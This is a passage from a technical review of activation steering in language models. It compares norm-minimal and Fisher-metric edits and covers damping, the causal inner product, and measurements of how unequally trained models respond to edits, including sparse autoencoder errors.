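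Dropping that term loses nothing for the KL divergence from the model's own prediction. The gradient w̄ − w(y) averages to zero over y drawn from p, so G is the exact matrix of second derivatives. But the loss on a particular text usually has a nonzero gradient, so small edits change it to first order.

Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, tested both cases by adding random perturbations of several sizes to language models' activations. The formula ½δᵀGδ predicted the KL divergence well at moderate sizes, once the divergence was large enough to measure reliably. It predicted the change in loss on the actual next token much less well, and adding it to a gradient-based prediction made almost no difference. They counted fit scores below −1 as −1 when averaging, so the averages understate how bad the worst fits were. G can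 estimate how far an edit moves the model's prediction, but not whether the edit raises or lowers the loss on a given passage.

### Directions that cost nothing

An edit has zero cost under G if the later layers cancel it, so that Jδ = 0, or if it reaches the final activation but changes every logit equally. For example, the output of RMSNorm doesn't depend on the size of its input, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a model's final normalization is RMSNorm, doubling the activation just before it therefore leaves every probability unchanged, even though the edit is as long as the activation itself.

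Normalization inside earlier blocks doesn't have this effect. As Wang and colleagues point out, a change that normalization removes from one block's input still travels along the residual stream to later layers. Having many normalizations between an edit and the output therefore isn't enough to stop the edit from changing the output distribution.

Small edits in most directions barely change the output distribution. If ten tokens hold almost all the probability, their unembedding vectors differ from one another in at most nine independent directions. At the final activation of Llama-3-8B, that leaves at least 4,087 of the 4,096 dimensions in which a small edit has little effect. Park and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns non-negligible probability only to "father" and "uncle". H then contains almost no information about the direction from "father" to "mother", although a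 large enough step in that direction would make "mother" likely and greatly change the prediction.

G's estimate of how much an edit changes the output distribution is therefore reliable only for small edits. In the three-token model, a step of 3.90 along the low-sensitivity axis brings the third token to a probability of one third. The formula gives a change of 0.075 nats, but the actual change is 0.36 nats. G also covers only the next token, so an edit that leaves that token's distribution unchanged may still affect later tokens.

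### Edits at several positions

Contrastive Activation Addition, described earlier, adds its vector at every position after the user's prompt, so a single prediction can depend on many edits at once. Let δ(s) be the edit at position s and J(s) the Jacobian from that position to the final activation. The total shift is the sum of all the J(s)δ(s), and the cost is

½ Σ Σ δ(s)ᵀJ(s)ᵀHJ(r)δ(r), with the sums running over all pairs of positions s and r.

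The terms with s = r give the cost of each edit by itself. The remaining terms describe how edits at different positions reinforce or cancel each other. Suppose ten edits each shift the final activation of the three-token model by 0.01 along the first axis. Their separate costs add up to about 0.0005 nats. Together the edits shift the activation by 0.1, and the cost is 0.005 nats, ten times as much. If five of the edits were in the opposite direction, the total shift and its cost would be zero, but the separate costs would still add up to about 0.0005 nats.

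Scores for single positions can help identify which updates to skip. Mudarisov and colleagues define G over all positions jointly, then score each position by the sum of the diagonal entries in its own block. Skipping updates at low-scoring positions did much less damage than skipping them at random positions, and about as much as skipping them at positions chosen by attention weight. But these scores leave out the cross-position terms, so they can't measure how much a joint edit changes the output distribution.

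*Task-Induced Riemannian Metrics for Vision Transformer Feature Spaces* (Bond, Özlü and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this limitation for transformers that process images, where most tokens represent patches of a picture. It considers any metric that is a weighted sum of the edit's squared lengths at each token, with one weight per token. Suppose the output is highly sensitive to a joint direction that is spread evenly over the tokens. Such a metric gives that direction the same expected cost as a random one, because a random direction also spreads its length evenly on average and the metric depends only on the edit's length at each token. If each token's share of the squared length is within a fraction ζ of an equal share, the two expected costs differ by at most that fraction.

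In the paper's measurements, the sensitive directions of a depth-estimation model were spread almost perfectly evenly. A small network trained to predict each token's importance reached a rank correlation of only 0.20 with the true scores. For DINOv2, a model that summarizes an image in one vector, a few tokens dominated and the correlation was 0.998. These figures fit the theorem but don't test it directly. A direct test would measure how well the scores predict the effect of a joint edit.

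Bond and colleagues measure output changes by Euclidean distance instead of Fisher information, but their proof doesn't depend on that choice. It would apply to a language model wherever the directions that most change the output are spread evenly over positions. But it covers only a single weight per token. Keeping the whole block J(s)ᵀHJ(s) for each position would distinguish directions within it, but would still miss how edits at different positions reinforce or cancel each other.

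### Using G without building it

G is often too large to compute directly. Building J for one position in Llama-3-8B would take thousands of derivative calculations for every prompt. Bond and colleagues estimate that the full matrix for all 257 tokens of an image in a common vision transformer has about 40 billion entries. Most uses of G need only its product with a vector v, which one can compute without forming J or G.

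The calculation starts with the Jacobian-vector product Jv, the rate at which the final activation changes as h moves along v. Wang and colleagues obtain Jv by running the later layers from h + εv and h − εv, with ε = 0.0001, and dividing the difference by 2ε. Multiplying Jv by U gives a list of logit changes u. Subtracting the average change ū from each u(y) and multiplying the result by p(y) takes one pass over the vocabulary. Ordinary backpropagation then carries these products back to h and yields Gv. The cost of a single candidate edit is half the variance of the logit changes, so computing it doesn't require the backward pass.

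Wang and colleagues reduce the computation further in 8-billion-parameter models by keeping only the 1,000 most probable tokens. They multiply G by 70 random vectors, then by 70 more vectors derived from the results. These 140 products are enough to estimate the 50 directions with the highest costs, along with the costs themselves.

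## Which edit is cheapest under an output-based cost?

Let q be the gradient of the concept score at the activation h, so that a small edit δ changes the score by about qᵀδ. For a probe on h, q is the probe vector. For a probe β on the final activation, the chain rule gives q = Jᵀβ, which takes one backward pass to compute. For a given change in score, the edit with the smallest Euclidean norm moves along q. If we measure edits by ½δᵀGδ instead, the smallest one moves along G⁻¹q, which is known as the natural gradient in research on neural network training.

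### The natural gradient

The direction in which a function changes fastest depends on how one measures the size of a step, because "fastest" means the most change per unit of step. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* states that if the squared size of a step d is dᵀAd, the steepest direction is A⁻¹ times the ordinary gradient. Euclidean length corresponds to A = I and gives the gradient itself. Measuring a small step by the KL divergence it causes makes A the Fisher matrix, up to a constant factor.

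In the three-token model from the previous section, H = diag(0.99, 0.0099) at the activation (0, −3.90). Suppose a score has the gradient (1, 1). A step along the second axis has a hundredth of the output-based cost of an equal step along the first, so the natural gradient puts a hundred times as much weight on the second.

Sohl-Dickstein (2012), in *The Natural Gradient by Analogy to Signal Whitening*, explains the idea by comparison with whitening, a change of coordinates that gives every direction the same scale. Here the new coordinates are √G·h, and a step's output-based cost is half its squared Euclidean length in those coordinates. The gradient there is (√G)⁻¹q. Converting that direction back to the original coordinates multiplies it by (√G)⁻¹ again, which gives G⁻¹q. The edit with the lowest output-based cost is therefore the norm-minimal edit in coordinates where length measures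 the change in output.

The method comes from work on training. Amari (1996), in *Neural Learning in Structured Parameter Spaces*, argued that the natural gradient is the true direction of steepest descent for a network's weights. Amari (1998), in *Natural Gradient Works Efficiently in Learning*, proved that learning from one example at a time with this gradient eventually does as well as the best method that uses all the data at once. Amari also suggested that the natural gradient might shorten the plateaus where training stalls.

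According to Martens, natural-gradient training often needs far fewer steps than ordinary gradient descent, but the Fisher matrix of a large network is too big to store or invert. Martens also shows that ordinary stochastic gradient descent matches the long-run speed in Amari's efficiency result if one averages the weights over time, although natural-gradient methods can still make faster progress early on. Popular optimizers such as Adam replace the Fisher matrix with a rough diagonal approximation that Martens considers questionable, so their success is weak evidence for the natural gradient itself.

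The undamped method also has a serious problem in practice when the Fisher matrix has very small eigenvalues, because inverting the matrix turns modest gradients into enormous steps. Shrinking the whole step to compensate also shrinks the parts that were already sensible. Damping instead limits movement in the directions with small eigenvalues. Martens reports that damped updates made much more progress than undamped updates rescaled to their best length.

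Low-cost directions cause the same trouble for activation edits, and the formula is again reliable only for small steps. The number of dimensions is less of an obstacle, since an activation has thousands of coordinates while a network has billions of weights.

Unlike a steering edit, a training step is meant to lower the loss, and Martens notes that limiting the step's KL divergence doesn't obviously make it lower the loss more than an ordinary step would. Martens prefers to justify the natural gradient on the grounds that the Fisher matrix approximates the loss's second derivatives. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) similarly points out that the natural gradient performs much like Newton's method near an optimum. Steering doesn't need this justification, because a small change in the output is itself the goal. Because the goals differ, results from training are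 poor evidence either way about steering's side effects, which need their own experiments.

### Solving for the edit

The problem is to minimize ½δᵀGδ among all edits with qᵀδ = ρ. Assume for now that G is invertible. At the minimum, no small adjustment that keeps the score fixed can lower the cost. The gradient of the cost, Gδ, must therefore be parallel to q:

Gδ = νq,

where the number ν is a Lagrange multiplier. This gives δ = νG⁻¹q, and the constraint then requires ν = ρ/(qᵀG⁻¹q). The solution, which Wang and colleagues use for steering, is

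δ = ρG⁻¹q/(qᵀG⁻¹q), with cost ρ²/(2qᵀG⁻¹q).

This is the Fisher edit. Setting G = I turns it back into the norm-minimal edit ρq/‖q‖².

In the three-token model, q = (1, 1) is the third token's unembedding vector minus the second's, so the score is the log of the ratio of the third token's probability to the second's. The norm-minimal edit is ρ(0.5, 0.5), and the Fisher edit is about ρ(0.01, 0.99). The Fisher edit is 40% longer, but its cost is about 25 times lower (0.0049ρ² instead of 0.125ρ²).

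The next table uses ρ = 1, which multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by 2.72. The KL values are exact.

| | Edit | Length | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | KL, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.010 | 0 |
| Norm-minimal | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.71 | 0.720 | 0.265 | 0.015 | 0.120 |
| Fisher | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.99 | 0.492 | 0.482 | 0.026 | 0.0069 |
| Exact minimum of KL | (0.02, 0.98) | 0.98 | 0.495 | 0.479 | 0.026 | 0.0069 |

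The norm-minimal edit raises the first token from 0.495 to 0.720, even though that token isn't part of the score. The Fisher edit barely changes it. For an edit this large, the Fisher edit's advantage falls from 25 times to about 17 times, because the quadratic formula is no longer exact for either edit.

The last row leaves the first token exactly where it was. A theorem by Park and colleagues explains why. At the final activation, the gradient of the exact KL divergence with respect to Δ is the new average unembedding vector w̄ minus the old one. Minimizing the divergence for a fixed probe score therefore requires

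w̄(new) = w̄(old) + tβ

for some number t. In the example, β is the difference between two unembedding vectors, so moving t of probability from the second token to the third produces exactly this change. The theorem holds for edits of any size, provided that a minimum exists. H is the rate at which w̄ changes with λ, so the Fisher edit is the first small step along the same path.

### Total change and off-target change

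The Fisher edit minimizes the total change in the output, including the intended change. As explained in the first section, it also minimizes the off-target change if every word pair shifts in the same proportion and the off-target measure counts each pair as one item.

Wang and colleagues report a different measure, which drops the concept tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities. They argue that this makes little difference because the concept tokens hold a small share of the probability in their tests. This conflicts with their selection rule, which keeps a position only if its three most probable next tokens are all concept tokens with a combined probability of at least 0.7, so the reported measure has a weight of at most 0.3 in the off-target divergence that the theorem covers. The remaining terms describe the word pairs' total probability and how the pairs divide it. An edit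 could therefore be optimal under the theorem without having the lowest value on the reported measure.

### Why a probe is not an edit

Turning a probe into an edit requires an inner product because the two have different units. If one coordinate of the activation were a length in meters, an edit to it would also be in meters, but the probe's entry would be in units of score per meter. Adding the probe to the activation would be as meaningless as adding a road's slope to its length. Park and colleagues call this a type mismatch. In their theorem, the probe is added to the average unembedding vector, whose units match the probe's.

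The metric G provides the conversion. It has units of nats per square meter, so G⁻¹q is in meters once scaled to reach the target. Unlike the norm-minimal edit, the Fisher edit therefore makes the same change to the model's computation whatever coordinates the activations are stored in.

Any other metric that transforms correctly would also pass the test, including one estimated from the covariance of ordinary activations. The case for G depends on the claim that change in the next-token distribution is the right measure of disruption.

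### How much more the shortest edit can cost

Substituting the norm-minimal edit into ½δᵀGδ gives a cost of ρ²qᵀGq/(2‖q‖⁴). Dividing by the cost of the Fisher edit gives

R = (qᵀGq)(qᵀG⁻¹q)/‖q‖⁴.

The ratio is easier to read in terms of G's eigenvectors, the perpendicular directions that G stretches without turning. Let g(i) be the cost factor, or eigenvalue, of direction i, and let s(i) be the share of q's squared length in that direction. Then

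R = (Σ s(i)g(i)) · (Σ s(i)/g(i)).

This is the weighted average cost factor times the weighted average of its reciprocal. The product is never below 1. It equals 1 only when all the directions in which q has a nonzero component have the same cost factor, which makes q an eigenvector of G. In that case the shortest edit also has the lowest cost.

Wang and colleagues also derive an upper limit. If κ, the condition number, is the largest cost factor divided by the smallest, then

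R ≤ (κ + 1)²/(4κ).

The limit is about 1.6 for κ = 4 and roughly κ/4 for large κ. The norm-minimal edit reaches the limit when q has half its squared length along the direction that affects the output most and half along the direction that affects it least. This is the case in the three-token example, where κ = 100 and both the limit and the actual ratio are 25.5.

The example is therefore a worst case. R would be only about 2 if q were (1, 0.1), which has 99% of its squared length along the high-cost axis, or if q were (0.1, 1). A large condition number allows a large reduction in cost, but the actual reduction depends on the direction of the concept's gradient.

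The same calculation works for a fixed steering vector v, such as a difference of means. When v is scaled to reach the target, its output-based cost is (vᵀGv)(qᵀG⁻¹q)/(qᵀv)² times that of the Fisher edit. This formula contains only one penalty, which depends on how v differs from G⁻¹q, so it is misleading for Wang and colleagues to write that such a vector "pays twice", once for assuming a flat geometry and once for departing from G⁻¹q. A difference of means could point closer to the Fisher edit than q does, and its cost would then be lower than that of the norm-minimal edit.

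The angle between two edits is a poor guide to this penalty. Wang and colleagues prove that an edit that reaches the target costs exactly ½eᵀGe more than the Fisher edit, where e is the difference between the two. This extra cost depends on how heavily G weights the direction of e as well as on the size of e, so a large difference can add almost nothing and a small one can add a lot. Two edits can therefore be nearly perpendicular and still have almost the same cost.

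An edit that reaches the target is longer than the shortest such edit by a factor of one over the cosine of its angle to q. At layer 3 of GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues found a median cosine of 0.13 between q and the solved direction, which implies an edit almost eight times as long as the shortest one. At layer 8 of Llama-3-8B, the median was 0.71, which implies an edit about 1.4 times as long. The edit that minimizes the output-based cost can therefore be much longer than the shortest one, which is a concern if the quadratic formula fails at that distance.

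### How Euclidean length comes back

So far we have assumed that G is invertible, but in practice it often isn't. When it isn't, some nonzero edits have zero cost under G, and their effect on the solution depends on whether they change the score.

If they don't, there are infinitely many cheapest edits, since adding a zero-cost edit to a solution gives another solution. Wang and colleagues break the tie by choosing the edit with the smallest Euclidean length. Their formula replaces G⁻¹ with the pseudoinverse, which inverts G on the directions with positive cost and leaves out the others. Choosing the shortest edit is reasonable because the cost is zero only to second order, so a long step in a zero-cost direction could still change the output.

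If a zero-cost edit changes the score, the formula implies that edits can reach any target score at zero cost. In Park and colleagues' example of a prediction concentrated on "father" and "uncle", HΔ = εβ has no useful solution for a male-to-female probe. They report that this happens often.

The usual remedy is damping, which replaces G with G + αI for some positive α. The edit then minimizes

½δᵀGδ + ½α‖δ‖²,

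the output cost plus a penalty on squared Euclidean length. In each eigenvector direction, the solution divides by g(i) + α instead of g(i). Damping hardly affects directions whose cost factor is far above α. Those far below α all get nearly the same weight, as they would in the norm-minimal edit. For the three-token example with ρ = 1, the edit changes with α as follows.

| α | Edit | Length | Output cost relative to the minimum |
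|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | (0.02, 0.98) | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | (0.09, 0.91) | 0.91 | 1.7 |
| 1 | (0.34, 0.66) | 0.74 | 12 |
| 10 | (0.48, 0.52) | 0.71 | 23 |
| Very large | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.71 | 25.5 |

A little damping has almost no downside here, and heavy damping restores the norm-minimal edit. Damping also resolves the "father" and "uncle" case. If Hβ = 0, the damped solution is β/α, which points in exactly the Euclidean direction. Park and colleagues take a small step, recompute H and repeat. The early steps spread the probability over more tokens, and H eventually contains enough information about the concept to guide the later steps.

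Because α has the same units as G, doubling the scale of every activation would change the effect of a fixed α. Wang and colleagues avoid this by setting α to the median of G's positive eigenvalues. This protects against rescaling the whole activation, but not against rescaling a single coordinate, because αI still weights the stored coordinates equally. Damped edits therefore lose some of the coordinate independence that made the Fisher edit attractive.

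Wang and colleagues also bound the error that damping introduces, but the bound is useful only when α is small compared with the smallest positive eigenvalue. With α at the median, the error bound can be nearly as large as the bound on the undamped solution. The damped edit is probably a compromise between two costs rather than a close approximation to the optimum.

Their implementation also departs from the closed form because the solved direction can have such a small component along q that reaching the target takes impractically large steps. They therefore fix the edit's cosine with q at 0.3 in GPT-2 Small and 0.5 in the 8-billion-parameter models, and use the solved direction only for the perpendicular part. This shortens the edit in GPT-2 Small's early layers but typically lengthens it in the larger models, where the median cosine was already between 0.68 and 0.87.

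These adjustments show that Euclidean length matters even when we measure an edit's disruption by the change in the output distribution, because penalizing length keeps the edit closer to the region where the quadratic formula works.

### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) had earlier also replaced Euclidean geometry with a matrix computed from the model, but they started from the meanings of words. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, they looked for an inner product in which unrelated concepts are at right angles. They call two concepts causally separable if either can vary while the other stays fixed. English-to-French and male-to-female are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not.

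Finding such an inner product directly would require vectors for a huge number of concepts. Park, Choe and Veitch instead assume that, for a word drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, knowing the value of one concept does little to help predict the value of a separable one. For example, knowing that a random word is French barely helps one guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. This assumption narrows the options but still leaves one free number for each dimension. They choose the simplest option and acknowledge that they have no principle for preferring it. This inner product measures unembedding vectors with C⁻¹, where C is their covariance over the whole vocabulary, with every token weighted equally.

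To steer, they average the differences between the unembedding vectors of pairs such as "king" and "queen". The resulting vector γ works as a probe, because γᵀλ tracks the log of the ratio between the two words' probabilities. They then convert it to a steering direction:

δ ∝ C⁻¹γ.

This has the same form as the Fisher edit at the final activation, with C in place of H. Up to a constant factor, C is the centered version of the logit metric from the previous section. Because C equals H when every token is equally likely, the causal inner product gives the Fisher edit for a uniform next-token distribution.

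As with the logit metric, the same matrix applies to every prompt, but real predictions are rarely close to uniform. In the three-token model, C = diag(0.67, 0.22), and the causal edit for q = (1, 1) is ρ(0.25, 0.75). At the activation (0, −3.90), a small causal edit has about 7 times the minimum cost, compared with 25 times for the norm-minimal edit. At (3.90, 0), where the first token has a probability of 0.98, the norm-minimal edit is within 2% of the minimum, and the causal edit has about 12 times the cost of the norm-minimal edit. A matrix that does not depend on the current prediction can therefore do better or worse than the identity.

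Park, Choe and Veitch tested the method on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. Adding the male-to-female direction raised the logit of "queen" relative to "king" but left the logit of "King" relative to "king" unchanged, as intended. But at the highest strength, the five most probable words after the prompt "Long live the" were "queen", "Queen", "lady", "woman" and "women". The last two are odd continuations, which suggests that the edit did more than replace "king" with "queen". All three researchers later worked on the 2026 paper that moved from logit differences to probabilities.

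They also reported that most of 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, with exceptions that mostly made sense, such as related verb forms. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* disputes what such results show. It applied the same whitening to emotion words, categories of random objects and random unembedding vectors from an untrained model, and all of them produced similar right angles. In spaces with thousands of dimensions, random vectors are nearly perpendicular anyway, and whitening pushes token vectors further apart.

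This is a good reason not to treat right angles as evidence that the matrix captures meaning. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), for example, takes near-zero causal inner products as a sign that concepts are approximately separable, but such a test needs a comparison with random concepts. The critique's claim that near-perpendicular opposites make it impossible to steer both ways is too strong, because a contrast between joy and sadness is a difference between two vectors, and one can reverse its sign whatever the angle between them. The critique also doesn't affect the link with the Fisher edit, because that link depends only on C being the covariance under a uniform prediction.

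## How unequal are the effects of edits of the same length?

The choice between the norm-minimal edit and the Fisher edit matters much only if, according to G, edits of the same length cause very different amounts of disruption in different directions. The 100-to-1 ratio in the three-token model was invented, so it isn't evidence about trained models. Researchers have computed G directly for trained models and have also compared the effects of real edits of equal length. Some of the best evidence comes from a dispute about interpretability tools, whose small errors act like accidental edits.

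### Measuring G in trained models

GPT-2 Small's activations have 768 coordinates, few enough to compute G in full. Wang and colleagues did this for 100 contexts at each of four layers, restricting the output to the 5,000 most probable tokens. The eigenvalues of G measure how much edits of the same length disrupt the output along each of 768 perpendicular directions. The paper uses three statistics to summarize how unequal the eigenvalues are.

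One is the distance from G to the nearest multiple of the identity matrix, cI. Euclidean length can only represent matrices of this form. If the size of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, the best choice of c is the average eigenvalue, and the relative error is

‖G − cI‖/‖G‖ = √(1 − P/d), with P = (Σ g(i))² / Σ g(i)².

Here d is the number of coordinates and P is the participation rank. P equals d when edits of the same length have the same effect in every direction, and 1 when only one direction has any effect. Choosing c = 0, which means assuming that no edit has any effect, gives an error of 1. The errors in GPT-2 Small were between 0.978 and 0.996, so the best Euclidean approximation to G is barely better than assuming no effect at all.

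The effective rank is a rough count of the directions that matter. It is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the eigenvalues after each is divided by their sum. If ten eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is 10. The matrix H in the three-token example has an effective rank of 1.06, because one of its two directions accounts for 99% of the eigenvalue sum. The condition number, introduced in the previous section, is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest.

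| Layer of GPT-2 Small | Relative error of cI | Effective rank | Share of 768 | Condition number | Costliest direction against a random one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.996 | 18 | 2.4% | 9.5 × 10⁷ | at least about 125 times |
| 6 | 0.994 | 29 | 3.7% | 7.1 × 10⁷ | at least about 80 times |
| 9 | 0.978 | 117 | 15.2% | 5.0 × 10⁷ | at least about 23 times |
| 11 | 0.980 | 131 | 17.1% | 4.9 × 10⁷ | at least about 25 times |

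The last column follows from the relative error. The sensitivity factor of a random direction averages Σg(i)/d, and the largest eigenvalue is at least Σg(i)²/Σg(i), so the ratio of the largest to the average is at least d/P. At layer 3, a small edit along the most sensitive direction therefore produces at least 125 times the KL divergence of an average random edit of the same length.

The near-doubling of the condition number from layer 11 to layer 3 is weak evidence that G's eigenvalues become more unequal in earlier layers. Every normalization in GPT-2, including the last one before the unembedding, subtracts the mean of the coordinates, so adding the same number to all 768 coordinates has no effect on any block or on the prediction. G must therefore have an eigenvalue of exactly zero and an infinite condition number. A finite figure depends on a cutoff for tiny eigenvalues or on rounding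 error, since ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps only about seven significant digits. The effective rank is better evidence because it depends mostly on the larger eigenvalues.

Even a correct condition number would be of little use for judging a particular edit, because it only sets an upper bound on the disruption from the norm-minimal edit. Here that bound is more than ten million times the minimum disruption.

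For Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, Wang and colleagues estimated the 50 directions with the largest effects and computed the statistics from those alone. The median effective rank was between 3.2 and 6.1 at the layers they tested, or 0.08% to 0.15% of the width of 4,096. Using only 50 directions caps the effective rank at 50, or 1.2% of the width. They argue that these directions account for essentially all of the total effect, which is plausible given how low the effective ranks are, but many small effects in the remaining directions could still raise the effective rank considerably. If the other 4,046 directions shared 10% of the total effect, an effective rank of 5.6 would rise to about 15. That is still under 0.4% of the width, so the effects are very concentrated either way, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

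The choice of prompts probably lowers these figures too. The 8B measurements come from the steering experiments, which use only positions where verb forms dominate the prediction. When predictions are this concentrated, they are sensitive to few directions.

Mudarisov and colleagues avoid both problems by using ordinary text from three datasets and estimating the participation rank without discarding any directions. They multiply G by random vectors ξ whose entries are each 1 or −1. The average of ξᵀGξ is the sum of G's eigenvalues, and the average of ‖Gξ‖² is the sum of their squares. P depends only on these two sums. Across several models, the participation rank rose gradually with depth, as the effective rank did in GPT-2 Small, and stayed far below the model's width.

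### Sensitive and insensitive directions

These statistics describe a formula for small edits. To measure the effects of actual edits, Mudarisov and colleagues computed the top eigenvectors of G at each layer and split the activation space into the subspace those eigenvectors span and the subspace perpendicular to it. They added random perturbations of equal length from each subspace and measured the resulting KL divergence in the model's predictions. The experiment covered ten models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models.

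Perturbations in the sensitive subspace did orders of magnitude more damage than the others at almost every layer, and the gap usually widened towards the end of the network.

The experimenters used G to choose the directions, so for very small edits the gap follows from the mathematics. The experiment shows that the gap persists at the sizes they tested, after the edit has passed through all the nonlinear layers. It compares two extremes, and an edit chosen for some other reason, such as a steering vector, will usually have a part in each subspace and an effect somewhere between the two.

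The gap widens in later layers even though the rising participation rank means that the effects of edits are more evenly spread across directions. The effects may even out among the sensitive directions while they shrink in the remaining directions.

Mudarisov and colleagues also checked how well ½δᵀGδ predicts the KL divergence along the most sensitive directions. They used rank correlation, which measures how closely the formula's ranking of the edits matches their ranking by actual KL divergence. The correlation was highest for the smallest perturbations and generally fell as they grew. In their test with random perturbations, the formula worked well only at moderate sizes. The results probably differ because even a tiny step along a sensitive direction has a measurable effect.

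### Autoencoder errors as accidental edits

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers use it to look for interpretable features inside a model. The usual training objective is

‖h − ĥ‖² + a penalty on the strengths of the active features,

where ĥ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activation h. The reconstruction is never perfect. Putting ĥ in place of h while the model runs is therefore an activation edit with δ = ĥ − h. The training keeps this edit short in Euclidean length but ignores its effect on the output, which makes it a useful test of whether short edits are harmless.

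*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) recounts a result that the interpretability researcher Wes Gurnee reported in March 2024. Replacing an activation with an autoencoder's reconstruction of it changed the model's predictions much more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. Gurnee called the reconstruction errors pathological. They seemed to be small but to lie in directions that disrupt predictions unusually strongly.

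Lee and Heimersheim reran the comparison in GPT-2 Small on about 2 million tokens and got the same result. They then questioned the random directions. Gurnee's were isotropic, meaning that every direction was equally likely. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so an isotropic vector doesn't look like any difference the model normally encounters. Lee and Heimersheim tried two replacements:

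- the difference between two random vectors from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations;
- the difference between two real activations taken from unrelated text.

Compared with these baselines, the autoencoder errors no longer looked pathological. Their average KL was generally much closer to that of the new random edits, and at layer 6 the two nearly matched at every autoencoder sparsity tested. The match was worse at some other layers, and the paper does not explain why.

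The correction changes the conclusion about autoencoders, but Euclidean length is still a poor measure of disruption. Gurnee's measurements still stand, and at equal length the autoencoder errors did more damage than isotropic noise. Lee and Heimersheim showed that ordinary differences between activations do too, so the problem is more general than Gurnee's result suggested. Autoencoder errors are about as harmful as noise with realistic covariance, which is still a weak result for something designed to reproduce the activation.

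Later work supports the view that isotropic noise is a poor stand-in for these errors, because their directions aren't random. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its norm. It also found that the contexts larger autoencoders reconstructed poorly were mostly the same ones smaller autoencoders did.

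### Choosing a random baseline

The quadratic formula explains why the baseline matters so much. Suppose random edits have an average squared length of ε² and a covariance proportional to a matrix S. Their expected cost is

½ε² · tr(GS)/tr(S),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For isotropic noise S is the identity, and the fraction becomes tr(G)/d, the average cost factor over all directions. When most directions cost almost nothing, that average is very low. The cost goes up as soon as S favors the directions that G weights heavily.

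An edit with only a slight preference for sensitive directions can be much more disruptive than isotropic noise of the same length. For example, an activation space might have 1,000 dimensions, with a disruption per unit of squared length of 1 in ten directions and 0.001 in the other 990. Isotropic noise has, on average, 1% of its squared length in the ten sensitive directions, so its mean disruption per unit is 0.011. An edit with 10% of its squared length in those directions has a disruption per unit of 0.101, about nine times as much, even though the other 90% lies in directions that hardly matter.

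An isotropic random vector is therefore an unusually harmless edit, so comparisons with it can mislead. A steering edit of length 5 may disrupt a model even if the model tolerates random noise of length 10. Damage grows with the square of length, so at layer 3 of GPT-2 Small a small edit along the most damaging direction does as much damage as random noise more than ten times as long.

It is also a mistake to conclude that the model must use a direction for something because it affects the output more than random noise does. Lee and Heimersheim tested dictionary directions from several autoencoders, choosing features that were inactive in the text. All of them had a larger effect than isotropic noise, but some had a smaller effect than the covariance-matched baseline and others a larger one, depending on the autoencoder's type and sparsity.

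A baseline can also be too disruptive, which makes the edit under test look gentle by comparison. Some earlier experiments moved the activation h towards another, randomly chosen activation x. This step, along x − h, removes part of h while adding part of x. Lee and Heimersheim found that such steps change the output more than equally long steps along the difference between two unrelated activations. They connect this to a result by Jack Lindsey, also described in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024), that removing a feature from an activation did significantly more damage than doubling it. These two edits have the same length and differ only in sign, so the quadratic formula ½δᵀGδ predicts the same effect for both and cannot explain the difference.

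It is less clear whether matching the covariance is enough. Giglemiani and colleagues moved activations at layer 1 of GPT-2 Small towards either real activations or random ones with the same mean and covariance, and recorded the length at which the final activation began to change fastest. The average was about 21 for real targets and 26 for random ones. Lee and Heimersheim found almost no difference between real and random directions at layer 6 once neither contained the original activation, and they suspect that subtracting it produced the earlier gap. This doesn't fully explain the gap, because steps towards both real and random targets subtract the original activation. The two papers also use different layers and different measures, and Giglemiani and colleagues' main measure is itself a Euclidean distance.

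For a steering vector built from a difference of means, the difference between two unrelated real activations seems the most natural control, since the steering vector is an average of such differences. Isotropic noise is still useful for comparing an edit with the average direction, but it isn't a safety threshold.

The same caution applies to another common reference point, replacing the whole activation with zeros. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports on an autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4. The autoencoder scores 98.2% on a scale where zeros score 0% and the original activation scores 100%, but inserting its reconstruction raised GPT-4's loss to what one would expect from a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

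### Autoencoders that learn from the output

If Euclidean error is the wrong objective, one can train the autoencoder on the model's output instead. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) replace the activation h with its reconstruction ĥ, run the remaining layers, and train the autoencoder to minimize the KL divergence between the resulting prediction and the original one. The model's weights stay fixed. The objective still penalizes active features, but it no longer penalizes the distance between ĥ and h.

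The next table compares the increase in GPT-2 Small's loss when standard and end-to-end autoencoders replace the activation. The model's normal loss is 3.139.

| Layer | Standard: active features | Standard: added loss | End-to-end: active features | End-to-end: added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.4 | 0.101 | 18.6 | 0.043 |
| 6 | 42.8 | 0.228 | 39.7 | 0.099 |
| 10 | 74.9 | 0.202 | 62.3 | 0.131 |

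Braun and colleagues also matched the two types on added loss. At layer 6, a standard autoencoder with 69 active features and an end-to-end one with 27.5 both added about 0.14. The end-to-end edits were much longer, as measured by the Euclidean distance between the reconstructions and the original activations. Some of the extra length may be a change in the activation's overall size, which later normalization partly removes.

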